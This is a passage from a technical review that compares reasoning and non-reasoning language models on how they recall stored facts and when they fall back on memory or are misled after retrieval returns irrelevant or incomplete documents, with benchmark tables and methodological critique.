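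The reasoning versions usually recalled more. On medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%, compared with 54.1% for its instruction-tuned counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The traces suggest that reasoning models did this by recalling broader categories first. When asked what procedure code 57.95 means, a reasoning model recalled the chapter, then the range 57.0 to 57.99, and then the entry, replacement of a urinary catheter. The instruction-tuned model tried to name the entry directly and got it wrong.

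When Zhang and colleagues told the models to work through the hierarchy in this way, DeepSeek-V3's score rose to 71.7% and the gap fell from 23.7 points to 7.5. The instruction-tuned model had evidently stored much of what it had earlier failed to recall. The advantage was not universal, since the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the same on the obscure facts.

Zhang and colleagues warn that these pairs don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the public versions may differ in several stages of training, so they ran a controlled experiment on two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. For training, they chose questions that the models could not answer and whose terms never appeared with the answer's terms in a large sample of web text. For testing, they chose questions that the models also failed to answer but whose terms often appeared with the answer's terms, so the models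 had probably seen those facts in pretraining. The two sets covered different types of relation, so the training facts could not supply the test answers.

Both models started at 0% on the test facts by design. After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled 10.1% of them, and the 30-billion-parameter model recalled 7.05%. After supervised training on the same data instead, they recalled 0.96% and 0.64%. The researchers varied the smaller model's training method to find out what made the difference.

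| Training method | Test facts recalled |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on supplied answers | 0.96% |
| Training on the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new samples throughout training | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| Reinforcement learning, with new samples each pass through the data | 7.69% |
| Reinforcement learning, with new samples before every update | 10.1% |

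The model improved most when it kept training on fresh attempts of its own. Training on correct answers worked about as well as reinforcement learning, provided the model kept generating new ones. This fits with the weak results of distilled models, which learn from another model's traces. A version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.5% on medical codes, compared with 37.9% for the instruction-tuned version and 48.2% for the reasoning version. In 32 of 40 wrong responses, the distilled model wrote words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess.

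The 10.1% also means that about nine in ten of the test facts were not recalled. Most reasoning training targets mathematics and code, which may leave recall underdeveloped. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the closed-book recall of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The phrase did not improve the mathematics results of the study's four reasoning models, presumably because they already reasoned well in mathematics without it.

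### Memorized answers and reasoned answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* that reinforcement learning makes models rely less on memory, which is surprising if it also improves recall. They studied whether a reasoning model's answer comes from its trace or from a memorized link between the question and an answer. They call the memorized route "retrieval", but the study involved no documents.

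The researchers interfered with the reasoning trace and memory separately. To test the trace, they added a misleading cue at its end, such as a claim that a reliable expert favors option B. To test memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate a particular question with a wrong answer, then let it reason normally. They used only multiple-choice questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so a switch to the suggested or planted answer showed that the interference had worked.

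Both methods changed answers in every model. When the cue and the planted memory pointed to the same wrong answer, they worked better together than either did alone. When they pointed to different answers, some replies followed the cue and others followed the planted memory. Wang and colleagues also measured the probability of each answer as the trace progressed. In some cases the planted answer started out more probable than the correct one, but the gap gradually narrowed. In others it stayed more probable throughout, and the model sometimes wrote a trace that justified it. Distilled models wrote these after-the-fact justifications more often than models trained with reinforcement learning.

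Distilled models were easier to mislead than models trained with reinforcement learning by both methods, including the cue in the trace. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend more on memory and the others more on reasoning, but the measurements only support the narrower conclusion that distilled models were less resistant to interference in general. If the other models' answers depended more on their traces, one might expect a misleading cue there to sway them more, but it swayed them less. The two groups also came from different model families, which may account for some of the difference.

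The researchers then tried to make a model rely less on memorized answers. They argue that during reinforcement learning, a model can earn a reward by producing a memorized answer with an irrelevant trace, which teaches it nothing about reasoning. Their method, FARL, adds an unlearning step after each round of reinforcement learning to suppress memorized answers to the training questions. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 1,353 questions on mathematics and logic.

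| Training | Followed the false cue | Gave the planted answer | Accuracy in mathematics and logic | Accuracy in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Supervised, answers only | 39.2% | 31.1% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, with a smaller contribution from unlearning.

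The conflict with Zhang and colleagues is mostly about definitions. When a model lists the kings of Nepal and arrives at Birendra, every name comes from its weights, so the answer is parametric knowledge in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues would count the same answer as reasoning because it depends on the trace. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model rely less on memorized question-answer pairs and become better at reaching stored facts through reasoning. Memory fallback includes both routes, so we can't infer from a shift between them whether fallback becomes more or less common.

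### Checking a candidate and committing to it

Once a trace contains a candidate answer, more thinking could expose a mistake or lead the model to make one. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without documents. They lengthened the traces and counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know".

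Longer thinking did not reliably improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. The two Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short.

Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking. On the SimpleQA questions, the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions where the model had abstained at low effort. For two other models, wrong answers became less common with longer thinking, mostly because the models abstained instead. Grok-3 mini, for example, switched to abstaining in 93.1% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer. Extra thinking therefore mainly changed whether the models answered.

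In one of gpt-oss-20b's traces, a tentative "maybe in 2005" became "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported by invented details, and the answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens. The model still didn't correct it in the much longer text that followed.

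These results are compatible with the gains in *Thinking to Recall*, which compared thinking with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues also made that comparison and found that turning thinking on usually helped, even though extending it did not.

| SimpleQA | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
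| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

"Off" means minimal effort for GPT-5, which used no reasoning tokens at that setting. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, while Qwen3-8B recalled slightly less but abstained far more. Most of the effect of thinking on Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't show in its accuracy figures.

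Zhao and colleagues explain the limit on accuracy with information theory. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *x*, *M* the trained model, *T* all the text that the model generates while thinking, and *R* its reply. The model has no outside source, so *T* depends on *A* only through what training stored in *M*, and *R* depends only on the question and *T*. The data-processing inequality, a standard result, then gives

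$$I(A; R \mid x) \le I(A; T \mid x) \le I(A; M \mid x)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. However long the model thinks, its reply can't contain more information about the answer than its weights do.

A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are *m* equally likely answers,

$$\Pr[R \ne A \mid x] \ge 1 - \frac{I(A; M \mid x) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

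Suppose the question asks for the birthday of someone who never appeared in the training data. There are 365 possible answers and the model has no information about which is right, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. The true rate for guessing is 99.7%, so the bound is loose. The formula counts abstentions as errors, so it limits how often the model can be right but doesn't determine whether it guesses or declines.

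The same limit applies in RAG when the retrieved passage contains no information about the answer. Thinking can help the model recall the EU withdrawal period, which its weights almost certainly contain, but it cannot produce the opening hours of a shop the model has never encountered. Thinking can help more when the model has a useful document. On difficult research questions, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% when it could search for documents. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 points.

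### From better recall to more fallback

Better recall makes memory fallback more rewarding. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *w* points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's remembered answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected value of *p* − *w*(1 − *p*), which is positive when

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the model should answer when *p*, its chance of being correct, is above 50%. So if thinking raises *p* from 40% to 60%, the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses four points and a correct one gains one, the threshold is 80%, and the model should still abstain at 60%.

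This describes what a model would gain by answering. A model may not act on that gain, so this does not prove that reasoning models use memory more often after unhelpful retrieval. For example, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B discussed earlier almost always abstained when it received a random document, even though the answers were in its internal knowledge.

Better recall alone can also increase the number of remembered answers. GPT-5 might, for example, give half of the answers it knows when retrieval fails, whether thinking is on or off. With the SimpleQA scores above, correct answers from memory would then rise from about 10% of all questions to about 21% when thinking is turned on, even though the fallback rate stayed at 50%.

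## Whether reasoning models use memory more often than other models

Reasoning models can often recall more facts than other models, but this doesn't show that they use those facts when retrieval fails. In experiments on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, the difference in how often reasoning models and other models used memory ranged from very large to almost none. The prompts probably explain much of this variation, because some encouraged the models to use memory and others instructed them not to.

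### OpenAI's o1 and the ordinary models of 2024

Early research found that documents tend to suppress a model's own knowledge, even when they are irrelevant. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, measured this with the EchoQA benchmark. They asked six models multiple-choice questions without documents and kept only the facts each model got right. They then tested each model on those facts again with documents in the prompt. In the irrelevant condition, the model received one to four documents about something else. For example, a question about one person's occupation could come with text about other people's occupations.

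The basic prompt told the models to combine the documents with their own knowledge, and one of the answer options was "unknown". On a set of factual questions, five non-reasoning models chose "unknown" between 48% and 81% of the time, although they had already shown they knew the facts. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose it 6.1% of the time.

The paper's abstract presents suppression as a general tendency and omits this exception, which the main text discusses. Later work has repeated the general version. Jeripity Venkata describes suppression as a baseline across six models and three areas of knowledge, with models disregarding what they learned in training more than 60% of the time, a figure Cheng and colleagues gave for scientific knowledge.

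Retrieved documents can severely suppress what small models know. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), noisy search results caused a model with 7 billion parameters to lose 51.2% of the answers it had known, and one with 1.5 billion to lose 64.0%. They still lost 41.6% and 57.0% when retrieval included the right passage. The scoring required an exact match, so some answers counted as lost may have been correct but worded differently.

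The gap between o1-preview (6.1%) and GPT-4o (50.4%) is far too large to be chance, since each model was tested on about 2,000 questions or more. It also can't be explained just by o1-preview knowing more, because each model was tested only on facts it had already answered correctly. Step-by-step reasoning alone doesn't explain it either, because the researchers prompted all six models to reason that way.

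In another version of the test, the prompt required models to write down what they knew before answering, and the "unknown" rate fell to 0.5% for GPT-4o and 1.0% for o1-preview. GPT-4o could therefore recall the facts when prompted to, and the two models differed mainly in what they did by default when a document was present.

A related biology test had a similar result. Each question required one fact from the document and one from memory. Adding the document made all five ordinary models choose "unknown" more often, while o1-preview's rate of choosing it fell from 65.8% to 46.1%.

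These results don't show that reasoning training caused the difference. GPT-4o and o1-preview both come from OpenAI, which has not published how it trained o1, and they may differ in many other ways. The initial screening also left o1-preview with 1,993 factual questions and GPT-4o with 3,001. If o1-preview answered "unknown" more readily during screening, its remaining questions would be the ones whose answers it had memorized most firmly. The "unknown" rate also sets only an upper limit on the fallback rate, because the 93.9% of o1-preview's replies that were not "unknown" include any wrong choices it made.

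### OpenAI's o3, Qwen3 235B and the CoPE scores

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, make a more general claim, that reasoning models use the supplied text less than other models do. Their scoring method, CoPE, applies the sentence-by-sentence entailment check described earlier to the short factual statements in each reply. The contextual-knowledge score is

$$\mathrm{CK} = 100 \cdot \frac{s}{n}$$

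where *n* is the number of statements in the reply and *s* is how many of them the supplied text entails. The rest of the reply, 100 − CK, counts as parametric knowledge.

The researchers gave six models sentences from Wikipedia articles and asked them to describe the topic "with this information". One test used 20 factual English sentences on each of 20 topics and measured the percentage of each model's output that the sentences directly supported. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 (49.58) and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B (55.30), scored much lower than the four non-reasoning models, GPT-4o (72.11), Llama 3.2 3B (73.13), Gemini 1.5 Pro (76.29) and Llama 3.2 90B (76.32). About half of what o3 wrote therefore had no direct support in the text, compared with about a quarter for the non-reasoning models.

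This test doesn't show that reasoning models use memory more when retrieved documents don't help, because its text was relevant and its prompt didn't forbid additions. A model that adds background to a helpful document might still decline to answer when a document is useless.

The score also reflects more than memory use. Tao and colleagues state that their parametric category includes generalizations and new inferences, which reasoning models may produce more often. As with other sentence-by-sentence checks, a longer reply can also score lower even if it uses the document just as fully. Some of the added material may be error rather than knowledge. Among replies with little support from the document, those from the reasoning models were less accurate than those from the large ordinary models.

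In the same study, Tao and colleagues replaced names in the text to make every sentence false. If the reasoning models had relied heavily on memory rather than the text, their scores should have dropped sharply, but o3's fell by only 3.2 points and Qwen3's by 2.5. The ordinary models' scores fell by 2.7 to 11.3 points. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet and colleagues likewise found that when models answered questions about altered documents incorrectly, they seldom gave the remembered answer.

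Both reasoning models scored higher when half the sentences were false than when all were true. For o3, the score rose from 49.58 to 55.75 when the true sentences came first. With only 20 topics, the scores evidently shift by several points for reasons that have little to do with memory.

The six models also come from four companies and vary greatly in size. Tao and colleagues did test step-by-step reasoning within one ordinary model, Llama 3.2 90B, by changing the prompt. The reasoning prompt raised the model's CK score, although it also made the model cover less of the text. Prompting a model to reason is not the same as training it to reason, but the result does not support the idea that writing out reasoning steps is enough to lower the score.

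### DeepSeek-R1 and V3

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are more closely matched because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave both models 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with passages that were correct, false or unhelpful.

The two models behaved almost identically. After unhelpful passages, R1 replied "I don't know" 94% of the time and V3 93%, a difference of one question. After false passages, both gave the passage's false answer 78% of the time. After correct passages, R1 gave the expected answer 70% of the time and V3 69%. The figure for false passages may be higher partly because the researchers asked for one-word false answers, which are easier to find in a reply when scoring it.

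The models probably refused because the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if the passage did not contain or imply the answer. A model that followed this instruction would refuse even if it remembered the fact, so the 94% mostly measures how often the models followed the instruction. The results also don't separate out the questions each model could answer without the passage, which is necessary to calculate a fallback rate.

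Marjanović and colleagues produced the unhelpful passages by asking GPT-4o-mini for text that was true and resembled the question but had nothing to do with the answer. In this report's terms, these passages are closer to hard negatives than to irrelevant text.

R1's responses averaged 1,311 tokens with these passages, compared with 199 for correct passages and 219 for false ones, so the model generated much more text before it refused. In one printed trace, R1 was asked where one crosses the Arctic Circle in Norway and was given a passage about fjords, festivals and Vikings. It recalled the Saltfjellet mountains, noted that the passage didn't mention them, and considered whether to report that the answer was missing. It then gave the remembered answer, which was correct.

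With a false passage that put the crossing at Oslo, R1 also recalled Saltfjellet and noted that Oslo is too far south, but it answered "Oslo" because the question came with that passage. Saltfjellet appeared in both traces, but R1 used this memory only when the passage offered no answer. One example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why a model's response to false documents is a poor guide to its fallback rate.

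R1 and V3 are still not a perfect match. R1's later training included about 200,000 examples that did not involve reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety as well as for reasoning. Under a strict prompt, all these differences together had almost no effect on refusals. With a prompt that permits memory, the two models might behave differently.

### GPT-5, R1 and others when retrieval is incomplete

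Do and colleagues compared four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1) with four others (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout). They generated the 1,000 questions in their benchmark, IRB, from Wikipedia sentences and the sources those sentences cite. For the 800 questions without a false premise, they grouped the results by whether the model answered correctly without documents and whether the search found all the cited sources. The table gives the range of correct answers in each group.

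| Right without documents | All sources found | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 94.7–96.9% | 88.5–97.4% |
| Yes | No | 82.1–90.0% | 68.2–77.8% |
| No | Yes | 84.4–88.2% | 82.3–87.7% |
| No | No | 45.2–54.1% | 40.2–54.2% |

The row where memory was right and retrieval failed is the only one in which every reasoning model outscored every ordinary model. On average, the reasoning models scored 14 points higher in that row and two to four points higher in the others. A general advantage in reading or answering would probably have raised their scores more evenly across the rows.

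However, Do and colleagues counted retrieval as failed if any cited source was missing from the top five results, so the remaining documents could still contain the answer. This probably happened often, because models were right about half the time even when memory and retrieval had both failed.

The reasoning used to correct for lucky guesses can also roughly correct for answers that came from the documents. This correction assumes that the documents alone would yield a correct answer as often on known questions as on unknown ones, about 51% of the time for the reasoning models and 47% for the others. The average scores of 87% and 73% then imply that memory supplied the correct answer to about 74% of the remaining questions for the reasoning models and 49% for the others. The gap remains, but the assumption is uncertain because known questions may concern subjects that more documents cover.

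Some of the scores also come from very few questions. Llama 4 Scout answered only about 60 of the 800 questions without documents, and retrieval failed on only some of those. GPT-5 answered about 310. The sets of known questions therefore differed between models in both content and size. The other 200 questions contained a false premise. GPT-4.1 scored 100% on those where its memory was right and retrieval was wrong, but that score covers at most about two questions, because it had recognized only about two of the false premises without documents.

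The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and differs from it in other ways, and the comparison included no Llama reasoning model. Reasoning models were not always better at avoiding errors. After failed retrieval, Llama 3.3 answered 18.3% of all questions wrongly, almost the same as GPT-5's 18.1% and less than R1's 25.7%, mainly because Llama declined to answer 52.0% of the time.

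R1 behaved very differently in this experiment and the one with V3. It refused 94% of the time when the prompt told it to rely on the passage. In IRB, where the prompt encouraged "I don't know" but the documents were often partly useful, it refused 38.6% of the time after failed retrieval. No single fallback rate could describe R1 in both settings, but the passages and questions differed as well as the prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

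### Qwen models with thinking on and off

Comparing the same model with thinking switched on and off avoids the differences between companies and model generations. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 12 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, pairs each question with two nearly identical texts, one of which contains the key fact. In the other, they removed the fact, replaced it or made it vague, so the text usually stayed on topic. They instructed the models to answer only from the text and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient.

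Thinking made ten of the 12 models more likely to answer when the fact was missing, raising the rate by 15 to 36 percentage points. For Qwen3.6-27B, one of the newest, it rose from 27.9% to 56.6%. The rate fell for the other two models, from 32.1% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and by one point for Qwen3.5-2B.

These answers broke the instructions, but they did not all come from memory. A model could also have guessed or misread the text. Results from Qwen3 models of different sizes suggest more than one cause. With thinking on, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) answered 84.3% of the time when the fact was missing, compared with 41.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 56.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest model probably knows the fewest facts, so many of its answers must have been invented. Memory may explain more of the increase among the larger models.

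Zhang, Peng and colleagues also counted how often models answered correctly without being given the key fact, which they call internal knowledge leakage. Every model did this to some extent, and in most families larger models did it more often. Leakage is a better indicator of memory than the total number of answers, though it includes lucky guesses.

Thinking also affected how often the models abstained when the text contained the answer. These needless abstentions became less common in the ten models that thinking had made more likely to answer when the text lacked the fact. For Qwen3-8B, they fell from 26.6% to 6.2%. They became slightly more common in the other two models. Thinking therefore seems to have changed how readily the models answered in general, which need not involve a preference for memory over documents.

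Even a rise in leakage would not prove that a model's fallback rate had risen, because thinking also changes which facts the model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, none of which were given documents. With thinking, accuracy rose in 18 pairs, by as much as 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell by 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the paper attributes most such drops to more frequent refusals.

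How much reasoning increases answers from memory also depends on the questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. A benchmark about obscure subjects could therefore show a larger increase in remembered answers even if the model's tendency to use its memory stayed the same.

### Claude and repeated searches

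*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including some from Anthropic, on chemistry questions that required up to four linked facts. It used a different kind of RAG system, in which the model can search up to five times before it answers. The study measured how often a model gave a wrong answer after searching when it had been right with no documents.

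On average, the models lost 6.7% of their correct answers this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the fewest (2.7%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.4%). Two ordinary models, Mistral Large (14.1%) and Llama 3.3 70B (11.7%), lost the most. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that the Claude models are better at recognizing when to ignore irrelevant search results.

That is one possible explanation, but a model could also keep its correct answer because the search found it. The searches often succeeded, and the model was instructed to base its final answer strictly on the retrieved passages. Some losses may also be unrelated to retrieval, since a model may answer a difficult question correctly once and get it wrong the next time.

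Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning, it answered 39.8% of questions correctly from memory and 86.1% after searching. Without reasoning, it answered 37.5% correctly from memory and 84.5% after searching. These small differences suggest that reasoning mode is not the main reason for Claude's strong results, but they don't measure how often either mode relied on memory.

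Reasoning models also differed from one another. GPT-5 often stopped after a single search, even on questions that needed three or four linked facts, which Astaraki and colleagues interpret as relying on its internal knowledge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after one search, the question usually needed only one or two facts.

### The evidence by model family

The table gives a representative comparison from each experiment. The reasoning model, or the setting with thinking on, comes first.

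| Family and comparison | Source | Passages | Did the prompt permit memory? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o1-preview and GPT-4o | Cheng and colleagues | Irrelevant | Yes | "Unknown" on known facts | 6.1% and 50.4% |
| OpenAI: o3 and GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | Relevant | Not mentioned | Share of the reply that the text supports | 49.6% and 72.1% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 | Do and colleagues | Some sources missing | It encouraged "I don't know" | Correct answers on known questions | 87.9% and 68.9% |
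| DeepSeek: R1 and V3 | Marjanović and colleagues | On topic, without the answer | No | "I don't know" | 94% and 93% |
| Alibaba: Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on and off | Zhang, Peng and colleagues | Key fact missing | No | Any answer, right or wrong | 56.6% and 27.9% |
| Alibaba: Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on and off | Zhang, Peng and colleagues | Key fact missing | No | Any answer, right or wrong | 17.3% and 32.1% |
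| Anthropic and Meta: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B | Astaraki and colleagues | Results of repeated searches | No | Known answers lost | 3.4% and 11.7% |

It is well established that OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o behave differently when given irrelevant documents, a prompt that permits memory, and questions about facts that each model knows. The cause is unknown. The GPT-5 result is in the same direction, but the test conditions were weaker. o3's low CK score could have several explanations that don't involve memory.

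In the comparison of Alibaba's Qwen models, only the thinking setting changed, so thinking itself made most of them answer more often when the text was insufficient. It is uncertain how much of that increase came from memory, and Qwen3.5-9B showed the opposite result, so the effect can vary within a family. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 refused equally often, but their instruction left little room for them to differ.

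Comparisons between models from different companies are the hardest to interpret, because ordinary models can differ widely without any reasoning training. In PFaithBench, when the key fact was missing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 48.7% of the time, while Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, answered 12.2%. This 36-point gap is as large as the largest effect of thinking in any Qwen model. Claude's advantage over Llama and Mistral could easily come from such differences in ordinary training.

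A decisive test would change only the reasoning, use irrelevant passages, permit memory, and count only questions the model can already answer from memory. None of the comparisons in the table meets all four conditions. Thakur and colleagues met two by switching thinking on and off in 13 models and letting them use memory, but they mainly studied abstention, which a later section covers. The newest reasoning model in the table is Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, so the results may not hold for the largest models of late 2026.

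## When irrelevant documents mislead the reasoning

Instead of falling back on memory, a model can base its answer on text that is irrelevant to the question. It would do this if it answered the shopper with "30 days" from the page about exchanges in shops. Reasoning models can make this mistake even when they can answer correctly from memory or the prompt contains the right passage.

### Retrieval scores on NoisyBench

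In January 2026, *Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench, a set of 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. Three of these test retrieval, and the others test reasoning, alignment and tool use. The researchers tested seven reasoning models on the questions under four conditions: no added text, random documents, unrelated chat conversations, and hard negatives. The added text usually exceeded 12,000 tokens, over twice what the Azure product described earlier supplies by default.

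The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on two of the retrieval datasets. The researchers generally sampled eight answers per question and gave credit if any was right, so accuracy with a single answer would be lower.

| Model | MultihopRAG: nothing added | Random documents | Hard negatives | Musique: nothing added | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
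| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.0 | 71.0 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

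Hard negatives usually lowered scores far more than random documents did. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the exception on MultihopRAG, where its score fell by 29 points with random documents and about 7 with hard negatives. Unrelated chat conversations generally had a moderate effect on these datasets, and they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's MultihopRAG score by only 1.2 points.

The differences between models are less certain. Another table in the same paper gives Qwen3-30B-A3B a score of 61.0 instead of 28.0 on MultihopRAG with hard negatives, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The two models that held up best against hard negatives, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, were also the only two the researchers ran through the Together AI service, so part of the pattern could come from the set-up.

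The paper doesn't state whether the passages that support the answer stayed in the input alongside the hard negatives, but its examples suggest that they did. In one example, the question is who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often. The added text includes fans' comments about Taylor Swift, but also a passage that names the sound engineer Serban Ghenea as the most frequent winner. The scores with nothing added also suggest that the supporting passages were present. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 70% on Musique, whereas the much larger Qwen3-32B scored only 8.6% in the closed-book test described earlier. That test used stricter scoring, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

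NoisyBench's retrieval scores mostly show whether useless text stops a model from using a good passage. They don't measure how often a model falls back on its own knowledge, because a correct answer could come from the passage or from memory.

One of the printed traces shows how a model can go wrong even when the right passage is available. The question was which city is the highest in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The model correctly identified the state as Texas and noted that the documents gave an elevation for Fort Davis, the expected answer. It then went on to discuss passages about Tennessee, Nevada and the Great Lakes, considered Fort Stockton, and answered "Austin" on the grounds that Dell has its headquarters there. Neither the documents nor accurate knowledge of Texas would support that answer.

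The benchmark did not test non-reasoning models, so it can't show whether reasoning makes distraction more or less likely. In the IRB comparison in the previous section, reasoning models were better than non-reasoning ones at keeping a correct answer when retrieval failed. Among six Qwen3 models, resistance to distraction improved clearly from 4 to 8 billion parameters but hardly at all from 14 to 32 billion.

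### The average behind the largest losses

The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model tested, and it depends heavily on how the researchers averaged the 11 scores. They used the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

where *n* is the number of datasets and *x<sub>i</sub>* the score on each. A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so one bad result can dominate the average.

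With random documents, the harmonic mean of the distilled model's 11 scores fell from 32.4 to 11.6, a loss of 64%. Much of that loss comes from one tool-use test, which simulates customer service for a shop, where the score fell from 10.2 to 1.7. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a very low score reduces it sharply. The reciprocal of 1.7 is 0.588, which is 62% of the total of 0.947 for all 11 scores. Without that test, the loss would be 33%.

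The model's average score across the datasets fell from 48.5 to 36.2, a loss of 25%. This average is the arithmetic mean, so a point counts the same on every dataset.

| Model and added text | Loss by harmonic mean | Loss by arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 64% | 25% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negatives | 81% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, random documents | 9% | 8% |
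| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard negatives | 38% | 29% |

The harmonic mean is a poor guide to retrieval, although it is a reasonable choice if a system is only as useful as its weakest skill. On MultihopRAG, random documents lowered the distilled model's score by only two points, while hard negatives lowered it by 47. Hard negatives also lowered its score on Musique by 52 points, so their effect on retrieval does not depend on the harmonic mean.

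The paper also claims that random text alone can make models misaligned, but in the full results, the score drops it cites come from hard negatives. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard negatives and DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, they scored 90.0 and 87.0. Some of the hard negatives contained stories about the people in the question. One question asked which of two parents strictly obeys their husband, and the correct answer was that there was not enough information. The added text described one of them accepting her husband's view, and the model chose her. The model based its answer on that text, so the text was not really irrelevant.

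### Longer traces and wrong answers

When the retrieved documents included hard negatives, accuracy fell as reasoning traces grew longer. The researchers conclude that letting a model think for longer can make distraction worse.

They first sorted each pair of question and added text into one of five groups by how similar the two were. When the text was more similar to the question, the models wrote more and answered less accurately. The length of the added text did not explain the longer traces, since longer texts went with slightly shorter output. This fits two results described earlier: DeepSeek-R1 wrote long responses to passages that resembled the question, and 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare made traces shorter.

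The groups contained different questions, however, and some groups may have had harder ones. Suppose a model uses 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, then uses 2,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40% right. Long traces will look harmful even if their length has no effect on accuracy.

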